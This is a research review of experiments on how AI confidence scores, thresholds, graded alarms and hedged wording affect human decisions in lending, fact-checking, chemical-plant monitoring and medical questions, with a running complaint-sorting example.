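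The size of a gain is much harder to transfer to other settings. It depends on how accurate people are without help, how accurate the AI is, and whether they make the same mistakes. A clerk who sorts 97% of complaints correctly can gain at most 3 percentage points from a sorter that is right 77% of the time, and could lose far more by accepting its errors. Participants who solve a quarter of the puzzles could gain up to 75 points and lose at most 25. Raees and Papangelis also list belief in one's own ability as a reason people decline AI advice, and experienced staff may have more of this belief than newcomers to a task.

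The betting game took an average of 6.7 minutes and the dating task about 17. Sessions this short can show a first reaction, but not whether clerks stop looking at the scores after three months or learn that "high" is unreliable for one kind of letter. The participants risked a few cents and knew researchers were watching. Li and colleagues point out that people may be more conservative in medicine or the military, where mistakes have more serious consequences.

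In all of these experiments except the betting game and the picture check, participants had to give an answer before they saw the AI's advice. This lets researchers measure over-reliance, but it also makes participants think about the case and commit to an answer. Rechkemmer and Yin acknowledge that their findings might change if participants saw the AI's prediction first. A clerk who sees the suggested queue first could rely on it more than these participants did.

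Error rates can look very different in more natural tasks. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), teams that answered questions with AI systems missed 3.9% of their opportunities for help, and AI advice misled them in 1.7% of the cases where they had started with the right answer. Part of the contrast with the city experiment arises because the two studies counted over-reliance differently. The 1.7% is a share of all cases where the team was initially right, including those where the AI may have been right too, whereas the city experiment counted over-reliance only among the AI's wrong answers. When the AI systems agreed on a wrong answer, over-reliance rose above 10%.

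A company can get more relevant evidence by running the comparison on its own complaints. It could show clerks a confidence score for a random selection of complaints, and later have other staff determine the right queue for each complaint. To have a good chance of detecting a fall in the final error rate from 5% to 3%, it would need about 1,500 complaints with the score and 1,500 without.

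## Experiments comparing a few bands, exact probabilities and automatic decisions

A confidence band contains less information than the score behind it, so a perfectly rational reader would never decide better with the band than with the score. *Calibrated Coarsening* (Dreyfuss and Hoong, 2025) proves this for a model of a person who makes yes/no decisions with an AI's help. It also shows that coarsening scores into bands can help a reader who gives evidence the wrong weight.

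### How less information can help

Suppose a sorter has only two queues, billing and delivery, which are equally common. In one group of complaints, it gives billing a probability of 0.60 half the time and 0.90 the other half. The sorter is calibrated, so a clerk who always chose billing would be right in 75% of these cases. After reading each letter, however, the clerk thinks delivery is twice as likely as billing. The sorter has already accounted for everything in the letter, so the clerk's impression adds no information, and billing is the best choice every time.

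The clerk doesn't know this and treats the impression as separate evidence. When the queues are equally common, multiplying the odds is the right way to combine independent pieces of evidence. A score of 0.60 means odds of 1.5 to 1 for billing. The clerk's impression halves them to 0.75 to 1, so the clerk chooses delivery and is wrong 60% of the time. A score of 0.90 means odds of 9 to 1, which the impression halves to 4.5 to 1, so the clerk chooses billing. Overall, the clerk is right in 65% of cases.

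Now suppose the screen replaces both scores with a single band, "billing, right in 75% of such cases". The odds are 3 to 1. The clerk's impression halves them to 1.5 to 1, but they still favor billing, so the clerk chooses it every time and accuracy rises to 75%.

The band helps because it makes the weak score look stronger. But it also makes the strong score look weaker, which does harm if the clerk's doubts are greater:

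| Clerk's odds for delivery | Accuracy with exact scores | Accuracy with the band |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1.5 to 1 | 75% | 75% |
| Between 1.5 and 3 to 1 | 65% | 75% |
| Between 3 and 9 to 1 | 65% | 25% |
| Above 9 to 1 | 25% | 25% |

The possible loss is four times the possible gain. Wrongly rejecting a score of 0.60 lowers a clerk's chance of being right from 60% to 40%, a drop of 20 percentage points, while wrongly rejecting a score of 0.90 lowers it from 90% to 10%, a drop of 80 points.

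Braghieri (2026), in *Paternalistic Information Design*, gives the general conditions under which coarser information fully corrects for a reader's bias. The categories must be "lossless", meaning they preserve the full value of the information, and "safe", meaning the reader takes the best action in each category despite the bias. The band in the example is lossless because billing is the best choice at both scores. It is safe only if the clerk's odds for delivery are below 3 to 1. Braghieri also finds that biases are hardest to correct this way in decisions where information is most valuable.

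### Where to put a single threshold

If the company knew the clerk's impression of each letter, it could choose a threshold to match. Dreyfuss and Hoong prove that, under mild assumptions, when a reader misweighs evidence, a single threshold tailored to their private impression always beats the exact score. A company rarely knows these impressions, so it needs one threshold for all cases.

They show that it is best placed at approximately the score where someone who had only the AI's score would change their decision. In lending, suppose a repaid loan earns g and a default costs c. If p is the probability of repayment, approving the loan is worthwhile when pg is greater than (1 − p)c, so the threshold for p is c/(c + g). The threshold is 0.50 if the two amounts are equal and 0.90 if a default costs nine times as much as a repaid loan earns. The cost rule for routing balances expected costs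 in the same way.

A threshold at this point turns the score into the AI's best recommendation. If the bank moved the threshold from 0.50 to 0.60, the display would advise against loans with scores between the two, although most of those loans would be repaid. The move could still be worthwhile if it made many more people follow the advice. Dreyfuss and Hoong argue that it usually wouldn't, because people hardly distinguish between a threshold of 0.50 and one of 0.52. Their approximation also requires that people who follow the advice have, on average, private impressions similar to everyone else's.

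The argument shows where to put a single threshold, but not that a single threshold is better than the exact score when readers' private impressions are unknown and varied. The table above suggests that this depends on how many readers have mild doubts and how many have strong ones.

### A test with loan specialists

Dreyfuss and Hoong tested their threshold in autumn 2024 with 149 loan officers, underwriters and loan processors in the United States, who had an average of 12 years' experience. The participants reviewed real applications to Home Credit, a multinational lender whose records show which borrowers repaid on time. They saw eight facts about each application, including the size of the loan, the applicant's income and three credit scores. The AI was a model trained on 300,000 applications, with an AUC of 0.79 and access to everything the participants saw.

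Each participant made ten practice decisions and then ten in each of five conditions, in random order. In one condition they had no AI, and in another they saw the AI's exact score from 0 to 100. In the other three they saw only whether the score was above or below a threshold of 30, 50 or 70. Correct approvals and correct denials each earned 10 cents, so the best threshold according to the theory was 50.

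| What participants saw | Right decisions |
|---|---|
| No AI | 67.8% |
| Exact score | 69.8% |
| Above or below 30 | 68.8% |
| Above or below 50 | 73.8% |
| Above or below 70 | 66.6% |

The threshold of 50 did 4 percentage points better than the exact score and 6 points better than no AI. The other two thresholds were no better than the exact score, so the benefit did not come from simplicity alone. Approving every application would have been right 66% of the time, and always following the AI would have been right 82% of the time.

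In this task, a threshold of 50 reduced the score to a recommendation to approve or deny. The message was the same for scores of 51 and 99, so it did not show how confident the AI was in each case. The experiment is therefore evidence that hiding confidence can be better than showing it, but it provides little evidence about labels such as "high", "medium" and "low".

The recommendation helped most where the AI was least certain. For scores from 34 to 66, participants were right 66.3% of the time with a recommendation based on the threshold of 50, 57.8% with the exact score, and 60.9% with no AI. At higher and lower scores, the recommendation improved accuracy over the exact score by about 3 percentage points. This fits the theory, since a score of 55 is weak evidence by itself but is more persuasive when grouped with scores such as 90.

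The size of the gain is uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for the 4-point advantage over the exact score is about 0.7 to 7.3 points. When Dreyfuss and Hoong adjusted for differences between the applications in each condition, the advantage fell to 2.9 points. About a third of the participants came from Prolific, an online research panel, or Upwork, a marketplace for freelancers. Without them, the estimate was still 4 points, or 1.8 after the adjustment, but neither figure was statistically significant at the 5% level. The 6-point advantage over no AI changed less, at 5.6 to 6.1 points in this smaller group.

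#### Speed and preference

Participants took 42.6 seconds per application with the threshold of 50, about 3 seconds less than with the exact score. Dreyfuss and Hoong attribute the difference to the effort of interpreting a number. A 7% time saving would matter to an office that handles thousands of cases a day, but the difference is only just statistically significant.

At the end, participants chose the kind of help they wanted for two more decisions. 69 people chose the exact score, 45 chose a message with a single threshold, and 35 chose no AI, so just over half preferred less than the full information. Those who chose the message were willing to give up an average of 3.8 cents of each 10-cent bonus for it. That is far more than it was likely to earn them, since an improvement of 6 percentage points is worth 0.6 cents per decision. They were either paying to save effort or overestimating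 the benefit.

These preferences are a poor guide to design. People who chose the exact score were willing to pay 2.5 cents for it but 3.1 cents for the simpler message they had turned down. Those who chose the message could also pick its threshold, and many picked one above 50, even though the threshold of 70 had produced the lowest accuracy. Dreyfuss and Hoong suggest that loan specialists learn to look for clearly good applicants and so want the AI to approve only those.

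A statistical model offers a better way to tailor the threshold. It used each specialist's past decisions to predict that 45% of specialists would do better with a threshold of 30 or 70 than with 50, and that giving everyone their best threshold would raise accuracy by another 2.5 points. Dreyfuss and Hoong have not reported a test of this prediction.

### Measuring what people do with each probability

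The loan experiment compared five displays, but a designer could create many others by changing the number of bands or the thresholds. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025, last revised August 2026) offers a way to predict which display will work best without testing each one.

Their method requires a single curve, V(x). Suppose an AI gives a calibrated probability x that the answer to a yes/no question is "yes". V(x) is the share of cases that people get right after seeing x. If the AI decided alone, its accuracy would equal its confidence, the larger of x and 1 − x.

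Comparing the AI's accuracy at each probability x with the accuracy of people shown x shows which cases to automate. If people shown a probability of 0.81 are right 79% of the time, the AI should decide those cases itself, because it would be right in 81% of them. This applies the cost rule, assuming that reviews are free and that reviewers' error rate can differ for each score.

The shape of V shows how much detail to display. Suppose people are right 64% of the time when they see 0.57 and 79% of the time when they see 0.81. If the two probabilities are equally common and the display shows both exactly, average accuracy is 71.5%. If the display replaces both with their average, 0.69, accuracy is V(0.69), which was about 69% in the experiment described below, or about 2.5 percentage points lower. Where V is convex, as it is here, showing exact probabilities gives higher accuracy than showing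 their average. Where V is straight, bands give the same accuracy as exact probabilities.

Bands are better where V curves downward, which could happen if even a mildly confident prediction made people stop checking. Accuracy might then be higher at 0.5, where people still check, than at 0.4 or 0.6. A single band covering all the middle probabilities would keep them checking.

The method assumes that people's accuracy depends only on the probability that the display conveys. The display's wording must make no difference, and people must be equally accurate with a displayed 0.70 whether it is the AI's estimate for that case or the average of a band containing estimates of 0.50 and 0.90. This is a strong assumption, so Agarwal and colleagues ran one experiment to measure V and a second to check the predictions.

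#### The measured curve

In July 2024, 1,501 people recruited through Prolific each judged whether 30 statements were true. The statements came from a Wikipedia-based database, and about 65% of them were true. GPT-4o, then a leading model, supplied the probabilities without internet access, and the researchers recalibrated them. Participants could look things up, and reported using outside sources for 64% of the statements. They earned 35 cents for each correct judgement and learned the correct answer after judging each statement.

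Participants were right 73.5% of the time, almost the same as the 73.3% that GPT-4o would have achieved alone. But they did well on different statements:

| Displayed probability that the statement is true | People's accuracy | AI's accuracy alone |
|---|---|---|
| 0.24 | 73% | 76% |
| 0.50 | 62% | 50% |
| 0.57 | 64% | 57% |
| 0.65 | 67% | 65% |
| 0.81 | 79% | 81% |

People did better than the AI when the displayed probability was between 0.33 and 0.69, and worse outside that range. The best policy is therefore to automate decisions on statements outside that range and leave the rest to people. The measured curve bends upward, so people should see the exact probability for the statements they judge. But three straight lines fit the curve closely, and Agarwal and colleagues predicted that three bands would do nearly as well.

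### Five policies compared

In September 2024, another 2,000 people judged 40 statements each, eight under each of five policies, in random order. For automated statements, Agarwal and colleagues calculated accuracy from the AI's calibrated probabilities. The last column shows the average time people spent per statement, counting the automated ones.

| Policy | Predicted accuracy | Measured accuracy | Human time per statement |
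|---|---|---|---|
| Automate confident cases, show exact probabilities for the rest | 75.1% | 74.9% | 20.0 s |
| Automate confident cases, show no individual probabilities for the rest | 74.8% | 74.7% | 16.0 s |
| People decide everything, with three bands | 73.2% | 72.5% | 44.6 s |
| People decide everything, with exact probabilities | 73.5% | 72.3% | 44.6 s |
| People decide everything, without the AI | 67.3% | 68.9% | 48.3 s |

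The predictions were accurate to within 1.6 points. The largest error was for people working without the AI, who did better than the curve implied, probably because statements on which GPT-4o is confident are also slightly easier for people, even when they don't see its probability. This violates the method's assumption, but by too little to change the ranking of the main designs.

#### Three bands against exact probabilities

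With three bands, people were right 0.2 percentage points more often than with exact probabilities. The 95% confidence interval for the difference is roughly −0.8 to 1.2 points, so any real advantage of exact probabilities is small. People spent the same time on each statement with both displays, unlike the loan specialists, who were faster with the simpler display.

The bands resembled a traffic light, with "probably false" below 0.40, "uncertain" from 0.40 to 0.68 and "probably true" above that. Participants saw only the average probability of each band, such as 57% for every statement in the middle one, without these words or any colours. Agarwal and colleagues did this to separate the loss of precision from the effect of wording. The result shows that people did not need to know whether a probability was 45% or 60%, but they might do worse with "uncertain" or a yellow light, which they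 could take to mean 50%, 30% or "look carefully".

A company could copy this display. Instead of "medium", the complaint sorter could show "about 7 in 10 of these are right", based on labelled cases. The clerk would get a number with a clear meaning, and the company would have to keep only three numbers accurate.

#### Automation against assistance

Automating the high-confidence cases improved accuracy more than any change to the display. When people saw exact probabilities, automating those cases was 2.6 points more accurate than leaving every decision to people, and it cut the time they spent by more than half. It was also 1.6 points more accurate than complete automation.

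Once the confident cases were removed, showing probabilities for the rest added only 0.2 points, which could easily be chance. This is because people see only the statements the AI is unsure about, and a probability of 0.45 or 0.60 then tells them little. For the complaint sorter, this suggests that the score is much more useful for choosing which complaints clerks read than for displaying to clerks as they read them.

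Another design would collect people's own probabilities and have a computer combine them with the AI's. Agarwal and colleagues estimated that the best possible combination would be right 75.3% of the time, only 0.4 points more than automating some cases and showing people exact probabilities for the rest. Sending each case to either a person or the AI, whichever was likely to do better, gave nearly all the benefit.

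### Why people lost accuracy when the AI was confident

A participant who saw a probability of 0.90 could have been right 90% of the time by agreeing with the AI. Participants who did worse must have given the AI too little weight relative to their own information, perhaps because they underrated the AI or overrated themselves.

The evidence suggests that participants were mainly overconfident in their own information. They were wrong about 29% of the statements they called certainly false and 16% of those they called certainly true. Agarwal and colleagues also estimated how participants combined the AI's information with their own. In a simple version of their model, a person raises the odds from each source to some power, then multiplies the results. If the sources are independent, both powers should be 1. The estimates were 0.8 for the AI and 1.6 for people's own information.

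Suppose true and false statements are equally common, the AI's odds are 3 to 1 that a statement is true, and a participant's own search suggests odds of 2.5 to 1 that it is false. Multiplying the odds correctly gives 1.2 to 1 that the statement is true, a probability of 55%. Raising the odds to the estimated powers reduces the AI's to 2.4 to 1 and increases the participant's to 4.3 to 1. The participant then gives the statement a 36% chance of being true and rejects it.

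According to a fuller model, removing this overconfidence would raise accuracy by 1.7 points, while correcting people's view of the AI would raise it by only 0.1. Persuading participants in the fact-checking task that the AI was reliable would have achieved little, because they already believed it. A lack of feedback doesn't explain their overconfidence either, since they saw the right answer after every statement. In an earlier experiment, radiologists gave the AI too little weight, but there was no evidence that they were overconfident in their own information. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that professionals may know their own abilities but distrust outside advice.

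#### Exaggerating the score

If people give the AI too little weight, a designer might overstate its confidence to compensate. Agarwal and colleagues calculated that the most effective exaggeration for their task would display any probability of 75% or more as 100% and any of 32% or less as 0%. If people took these figures at face value, accuracy would be 74.7%, nearly as high as with automation.

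But users would eventually notice that some statements marked 100% were false. Once they learned what the figures really meant, accuracy would be 73.3%, slightly below the 73.5% predicted for honest probabilities. The exaggeration would then only hide the differences between the scores. A band that displays its true average has a practical advantage because users who learn more about it have no reason to trust it less.

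#### Less effort on confident cases

People also spent less time on a statement when the AI was confident, about 40% less at a displayed probability of 1 than at 0.5. Part of this gap could exist without any display, since cases where the AI is confident tend to be easier. Compared with cases in the same probability range but without the display, showing the probability saved 7.0 seconds per statement when it was above 0.75, 4.4 seconds when it was below 0.25, and 1.0 second in between.

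This did little harm. Agarwal and colleagues estimated how often people would have been right using only the information they had gathered themselves. Seeing the AI's probability lowered that share by 0.1 percentage points overall, and by 2.7 points for statements the AI rated below 0.25. Confidence displays are also partly meant to move attention from easy cases to hard ones.

The effect can be larger in other settings. Agarwal and colleagues cite a 2022 experiment by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua in which more precise AI predictions reduced recruiters' effort by nearly 40%, and the recruiters made better decisions with a less precise AI. In that situation, V would curve downward in places, and a coarser display could be better.

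Yang (2025), in *Algorithmic Advice, Human Review, and Shared Liability*, reaches a related conclusion from theory. If even starting a review takes effort, the advice also influences whether a person looks at the case at all. The best advice is then designed around the beliefs at which people start or stop reviewing, and leaves out finer differences between scores. For a complaints office, that would mean a band labelled "worth opening the customer's file" instead of three bands of equal width.

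### What changes with a stronger AI

V describes people, so Agarwal and colleagues could reuse it to predict how the best division of work would change with a better model. They obtained and recalibrated probabilities from GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026, for 5,000 of the statements. With web search, Sol was right 86.4% of the time.

| | GPT-4o without web search | GPT-5.6 Sol with web search |
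|---|---|---|
| AI decides everything | 73.3% | 86.4% |
| People decide everything, with exact probabilities | 74.1% | 83.0% |
| Best division of work | 75.7% | 86.7% |
| Share of statements sent to people | 45.5% | 13.9% |

The gain from involving people falls from 2.3 points to 0.4. With Sol, people would judge 139 of every 1,000 statements and prevent about four errors, or one error for every 35 judgements. Most of those statements are close to the boundary where people and the AI are equally accurate. The calculation treats people's time as free, so an organisation that pays its reviewers would send them fewer statements.

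People who saw exact probabilities and made every decision themselves were predicted to be slightly more accurate than GPT-4o alone but 3.4 points less accurate than Sol alone, because a stronger model produces more confident predictions for them to override. A company that upgrades its model but still has a clerk decide every case could lose much of the benefit.

These figures depend on the assumption that people would respond to a given probability from Sol exactly as they did to the same probability from GPT-4o in 2024. That probably makes people look more useful than they would be. In the original experiment, participants could search the web and GPT-4o could not, so they often had information it lacked. Sol can search too, and a statement it is still unsure about after searching is likely to be hard for a person with a search engine.

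Agarwal and colleagues rechecked 20 statements on which Sol disagreed with the answer key and found that the official answer was wrong or ambiguous for 12 of them. Recalibrating against such a key makes a model's probabilities too cautious, so more statements appear to need a person. On the other hand, Sol gave rounded probabilities, which hide some differences between statements, and it might have found the published database online.

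### Why the two experiments disagree

Coarsening helped the loan specialists but made no difference to the fact-checkers, mainly because the loan specialists had no useful information of their own. The AI had already used everything in the application, and a specialist's opinion did not help to predict repayment once the AI's score was known. Overruling the AI lowered accuracy on average, so any display that made specialists do it less often was an improvement. The fact-checkers, however, could look up facts that GPT-4o didn't have, so they were right to rely on their own research when it was unsure.

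Agarwal and colleagues checked this explanation with their own data. When they looked for the display that would make people agree with the AI as often as possible, instead of the one that would make them most accurate, the best was a single threshold at about 0.52. This is almost exactly the threshold that worked for the loan specialists. Both experiments suggest that a plain recommendation makes people follow the AI more often. Whether that is desirable depends on what people know that the AI doesn't.

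If people know nothing more than the AI, however, automation is better than any display. Following the AI on every application would have been right 82% of the time, 8 percentage points more than the specialists managed with the best threshold. A plain recommendation therefore makes most sense where something other than accuracy requires a person to decide. Dreyfuss and Hoong argue that American lending is such a field, because lenders remain liable for discriminatory decisions and find it hard to defend a refusal that nobody can explain.

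The experiments also differed in other ways. The loan specialists were professionals who read a message in words, while the fact-checkers were members of the public who saw numbers. Each loan condition covered 1,490 decisions, whereas each fact-checking policy that left all decisions to people covered 16,000 judgements, so the comparison of bands with exact probabilities is much more precise for the fact-checkers. No experiment has yet varied only what people know, which would test the explanation directly. Dreyfuss and Hoong say they are running one in which participants have information the AI lacks, such as an interview.

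The number of bands may also matter. A threshold of 50 helped the loan specialists mainly by grouping scores of 51 to 66 with higher ones. A middle band from 34 to 66 would have separated those scores again and marked them as uncertain, and the specialists might have gone back to trusting their own judgement. An office that adopts "high", "medium" and "low" because a single threshold worked in lending could therefore lose that benefit.

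## Experiments with graded alarms and verbal expressions of confidence

Long before AI classifiers were common, engineers had to choose between alarms with one threshold and alarms with several. An alarm in a cockpit or control room usually has two states, silent and sounding. Designers tend to set its threshold low so that it rarely misses a real fault, but this also produces many false alarms.

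False alarms are most common when real events are rare. Suppose a fraud alarm catches 95% of fraudulent complaints and wrongly flags 10% of honest ones. If one complaint in 100 is fraudulent, 10,000 complaints produce 95 true alarms and 990 false ones, so about 9% of the alarms are true. People who see this many false alarms respond more slowly or stop responding, which psychologists call the "cry wolf" effect. They may then ignore the cases that the low threshold was meant to catch.

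In 1988, Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz proposed a remedy, the likelihood alarm, which uses extra thresholds to signal a possible event differently from a probable one. In their experiment, people did a tracking task while watching four numbers for a signal. An automated monitor indicated how likely a signal was, using colour or synthetic speech. Sorkin and colleagues concluded that such alarms could help people divide their attention without necessarily adding to their mental load, but the experiment had only four participants.

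The stages of a likelihood alarm are risk bands, not confidence bands, but the experiments still show how many levels people can use.

### Three stages against two

Wiczorek and Manzey (2014), in *Supporting Attention Allocation in Multitask Environments*, had 60 people run a simulated chemical plant. Participants calculated orders for chemicals while an alarm system checked a container of the finished product every eight seconds. They decided whether to repair each container, and lost two points for each unnecessary repair or missed fault.

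The two alarms in the experiment flagged the same 68 of every 100 containers, of which 43% were faulty. The two-stage alarm showed a red light for all 68. The three-stage alarm showed a red light for 16 of them, of which 88% were faulty. It showed an amber warning for the other 52, of which 29% were faulty.

Half of the participants had no way to check a container themselves. Among them, users of the two-stage alarm repaired 67% of the flagged containers, while users of the three-stage alarm repaired 99% of those with a red light and 31% of those with a warning. The three-stage users still ignored many alerts, but mostly the ones that were probably false. They also made fewer wrong decisions, completed more orders and trusted the alarm more than the two-stage users did.

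Even so, they repaired too many containers. Since both mistakes carried the same penalty, the best response to a warning that is right 29% of the time is to ignore it. Ignoring all 52 warnings would cause about 15 mistakes, while repairing a random 31% of the containers causes about 22. Psychologists call this habit probability matching, because people respond to alerts about as often as the alerts are true.

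Other experiments have had mixed results. Bustamante and Bliss (2005), in *Effects of Workload and Likelihood Information on Human Response to Alarm Signals*, found that people with a likelihood alarm responded less often overall but were better at responding to true alarms. Wickens and Colcombe (2007), in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences*, found no benefit of three alarm levels over two. Wiczorek and Manzey question whether that system was a likelihood alarm, because its levels showed the distance between aircraft.

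### A fourth stage or a better threshold

*Benefits of Decision-Support by Likelihood versus Binary Alarm Systems* (Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk, 2014) used the same plant to test whether a fourth stage would help further. The 44 participants could not check the containers, but they practised with feedback and then learned how often each kind of alert was true.

| Alarm | Light | Share with a real fault | Alerts per 100 containers | Containers repaired |
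|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two stages | Red | 43% | 68 | 38 |
| Three stages | Red | 88% | 16 | 16 |
| | Yellow | 29% | 52 | 12 |
| Four stages | Red | 88% | 16 | 16 |
| | Amber | 50% | 18 | 12 |
| | Yellow | 18% | 34 | 1 |

Participants made the most wrong decisions with the two-stage alarm, fewer with the three-stage alarm and the fewest with the four-stage alarm. The improvement came from fewer unnecessary repairs. The number of missed faults did not differ reliably between the alarms.

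The mistakes can be estimated from the response counts, because people without other information could not tell true alerts from false ones of the same colour. The table also includes a two-stage alarm with a higher threshold, which shows red for everything the four-stage alarm marks red or amber. Its figures assume that people repair every flagged container.

| Alarm | Unnecessary repairs | Missed faults | Total mistakes | Lowest possible total |
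|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two stages, low threshold | 21.8 | 13.8 | 36 | 30 |
| Three stages | 10.5 | 12.5 | 23 | 18 |
| Four stages | 8.8 | 9.8 | 19 | 18 |
| Two stages, higher threshold | 11.0 | 7.0 | 18 | 18 |

The fourth stage helped because people stopped repairing containers with a yellow light. It did not improve the best possible result. An ideal user would make 18 mistakes with either graded alarm, because an amber light that is right half the time gives no reason to prefer one action over the other. Wiczorek and colleagues suspected that their participants had treated the four stages as two, in which case a single, higher threshold should work just as well.

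Zirk, Wiczorek and Manzey (2020) tested this in *Do we really need more stages?* by adding the two-stage alarm with the higher threshold. They analysed results from 59 participants, about 15 for each alarm. Everyone who used the new alarm made the same number of each kind of mistake as one another, which is what would happen if they all repaired every flagged container and no others. They missed fewer faults than any other group, although their alarm was the most likely to fail to flag a faulty container. The low-threshold alarm flagged more faulty containers, but its users ignored many of the alerts.

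The four-stage alarm came second. Its users separated faulty containers from good ones better than users of the low-threshold alarm did, but not reliably better than users of the three-stage alarm. Ten of the 14 people who used the four-stage alarm ignored at least nine in ten yellow lights, as they did green ones. At least half responded to nearly all amber lights, as they did to red ones.

As with the loan specialists, a single well-placed threshold worked best for people who had no useful information of their own. But if everyone obeys the alarm exactly, the plant could repair the flagged containers automatically.

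The ranking of the alarms also depends on missed faults and unnecessary repairs carrying equal penalties. If the penalty for a missed fault were ten times as large, a repair would be worthwhile whenever the probability of a fault was above 1/11, or about 9%. People should then respond even to yellow lights that are right 18% of the time, and they might, but they cannot respond if the alarm stays silent. Zirk and colleagues therefore regard four stages as a good compromise where designers could be held responsible for faults that the alarm did not signal.

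The best number of stages may also depend on the system's accuracy. In *Human–AI Collaboration in Automated X-Ray Screening*, people searched baggage images with an AI's help. With two-level advice, they detected dangerous items better as the AI's reliability rose from 70% to 80% and 90%. With four-level advice, their performance rose at 80% but fell at 90%. Only six people worked at each level of reliability, so the drop may reflect differences between individuals.

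### When users can check for themselves

In Wiczorek and Manzey's experiment, the other half of the participants could click a button to see a picture that settled whether the container was faulty. Those with the two-stage alarm checked 92% of the flagged containers and repaired 1% without checking. Those with the three-stage alarm treated warnings in exactly the same way, but when the light was red, they checked only 37% of the containers and repaired the other 63% without checking.

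Checking greatly reduced the number of wrong decisions and removed the difference in accuracy between the two alarms. Based on the checking rates, the graded alarm still saved some work, since its users made about 54 checks per 100 containers, compared with 63 for users of the two-stage alarm. Across both halves of the experiment, people with the graded alarm also completed more orders. This suggests that bands may save time in a complaints office where clerks can open the customer's file, even if they do not prevent errors.

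Checking also changed trust over time. Trust rose slightly among users of the two-stage alarm and fell among users of the three-stage one. Wiczorek and Manzey suggest this is because three-stage users mostly checked warnings, and most warnings were false. A clerk who reviews only low-confidence complaints could likewise form a poor impression of a sorter that is usually right.

The picture in the earlier experiment was quick to open and conclusive, unlike most evidence in a workplace. Wiczorek, Balaud and Manzey (2015), in *Investigating benefits of likelihood alarm systems in presence of alarm validity information*, made checking more demanding and found no benefit of graded alarms over two-stage ones. The time saved in the earlier experiment may therefore not carry over to offices where a check takes several minutes.

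### What readers infer from a model's answer

A language model can express confidence through its wording, without colours or percentages. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, measured how much readers learn from such wording. In the first experiment, 122 people each read 40 answers with explanations and estimated the probability that each answer was right. They did not see the model's internal confidence, which the researchers calculated from token probabilities. The models tested are now several generations old.

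The table compares how well the internal confidence and the readers' estimates separated right answers from wrong ones, measured by the AUC.

| Model and questions | Model's internal confidence | Readers' estimates |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM 2, multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o mini, trivia | 0.78 | 0.59 |

The readers did only a little better than chance, so most of the information in the model's internal confidence did not reach them. They also tended to overestimate the models' accuracy, perhaps partly because the researchers deliberately included many questions on which the models had low confidence. The models were right on only 50% to 63% of the questions, so a reader who expected the accuracy of everyday use would have been too optimistic.

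In a second experiment, the researchers prompted the models to phrase answers with low, medium or high confidence and showed them to 179 other people. Low-confidence answers began with words such as "I am not sure", medium ones with "I am somewhat sure" and high ones with "I am sure". Readers' estimates rose with each step. The answers also came in three lengths, from a single sentence of about nine words to a long explanation (a median of 115 words for GPT-3.5). Longer answers made readers more confident but no better at recognising errors. The average AUC was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for single sentences.

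The wording in this experiment was unrelated to the model's internal confidence, so a reader could see "I am sure" on an answer with low internal confidence. To estimate the effect of linking the two, Steyvers and colleagues kept only the judgements of answers that paired "I am not sure" with internal confidence below one threshold, or "I am sure" with internal confidence above another. For all three models, readers' estimates in these judgements were better calibrated and separated right answers from wrong ones better than in the first experiment. They were still generally less well calibrated than the internal confidence.

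This is good evidence that three phrases can convey some of the information in a model's scores. But it is a simulation, since no participant used a system whose wording consistently matched its confidence. People who used such a system might learn to take the wording more seriously.

Better estimates did not improve participants' decisions. Participants also answered the multiple-choice questions themselves, and their answers were no more accurate when the wording matched the model's confidence. Across both experiments, people agreed with the model 82% of the time. When they overruled it, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions. As in the income experiment, knowing that an answer was doubtful did not help people who had no better answer of their own.

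Steyvers and colleagues offer two possible reasons why default answers sound too certain. One is that developers train models on people's preferences, and people like long, detailed explanations. The other is that once a model has produced an answer, it may generate text that supports it.

### "I'm not sure" against "It's not clear"

People can respond better to a doubtful answer if they can check other sources. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*, let 404 people use any source they liked to answer eight yes/no medical questions. Three of the four groups also saw answers from an AI search engine, which got four of the questions right. For two of these groups, half of the AI's answers began with a hedge, which was in the first person for one group (such as "I'm not sure, but it seems") and impersonal for the other (such as "It's not clear, but it seems"). The researchers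 chose at random which answers to hedge, so a hedge did not indicate an error.

| | No AI | AI without hedges | First-person hedges | Impersonal hedges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same answer as the AI | 58.4% | 80.9% | 74.8% | 77.6% |
| Right answers | 74.2% | 63.9% | 72.8% | 67.9% |
| Wish to use the AI (1 to 5) | – | 3.25 | 2.91 | 3.36 |

Compared with unhedged answers, first-person hedges made people agree with the AI less and answer more questions correctly. Impersonal hedges had smaller effects that could be due to chance. The direct comparison between the two kinds showed no reliable difference in agreement or accuracy, so these results don't establish that first-person hedges work better. The only reliable difference between the two kinds was that first-person hedges made people less willing to use the system.

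A comparison of hedged and unhedged answers within each group gives a different picture. The table shows how often participants' final answers were right.

| Hedge | AI right, no hedge | AI right, hedge | AI wrong, no hedge | AI wrong, hedge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-person | 92.2% | 89.2% | 43.6% | 52.0% |
| Impersonal | 94.8% | 83.1% | 32.8% | 48.0% |

The impersonal hedge had the larger effect for a single answer, but first-person hedges seem to have made people more careful throughout the session. When the AI gave a wrong answer without a hedge, people who had seen first-person hedges elsewhere were right 44% of the time, compared with 33% in the group that never saw hedges. Participants' explanations are consistent with this. Those who saw first-person hedges were more likely to blame the AI's limits (21% against 7%), which is a reason to doubt all its answers, while those who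 saw impersonal hedges more often mentioned conflicting sources or a hard question. These comparisons were exploratory and need confirmation.

Hedging at random helped in this experiment because the AI was wrong so often. Let g be the gain in people's accuracy from hedging a wrong answer, l the loss from hedging a right one, and p the probability that the answer is right. A hedge helps on average when

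(1 − p)g > pl, or equivalently p < g/(g + l).

For the impersonal hedges, g is 15.2 percentage points and l is 11.7, so hedging makes people more accurate only when an answer has less than a 57% chance of being right. For the first-person hedges, g is 8.4 and l is 3.0, which gives a threshold of 74%. These thresholds are rough and leave out the effect on unhedged answers. But they suggest that random hedges would make people less accurate if the AI were right 90% of the time, so a more accurate system has to hedge only the answers that fall below the threshold.

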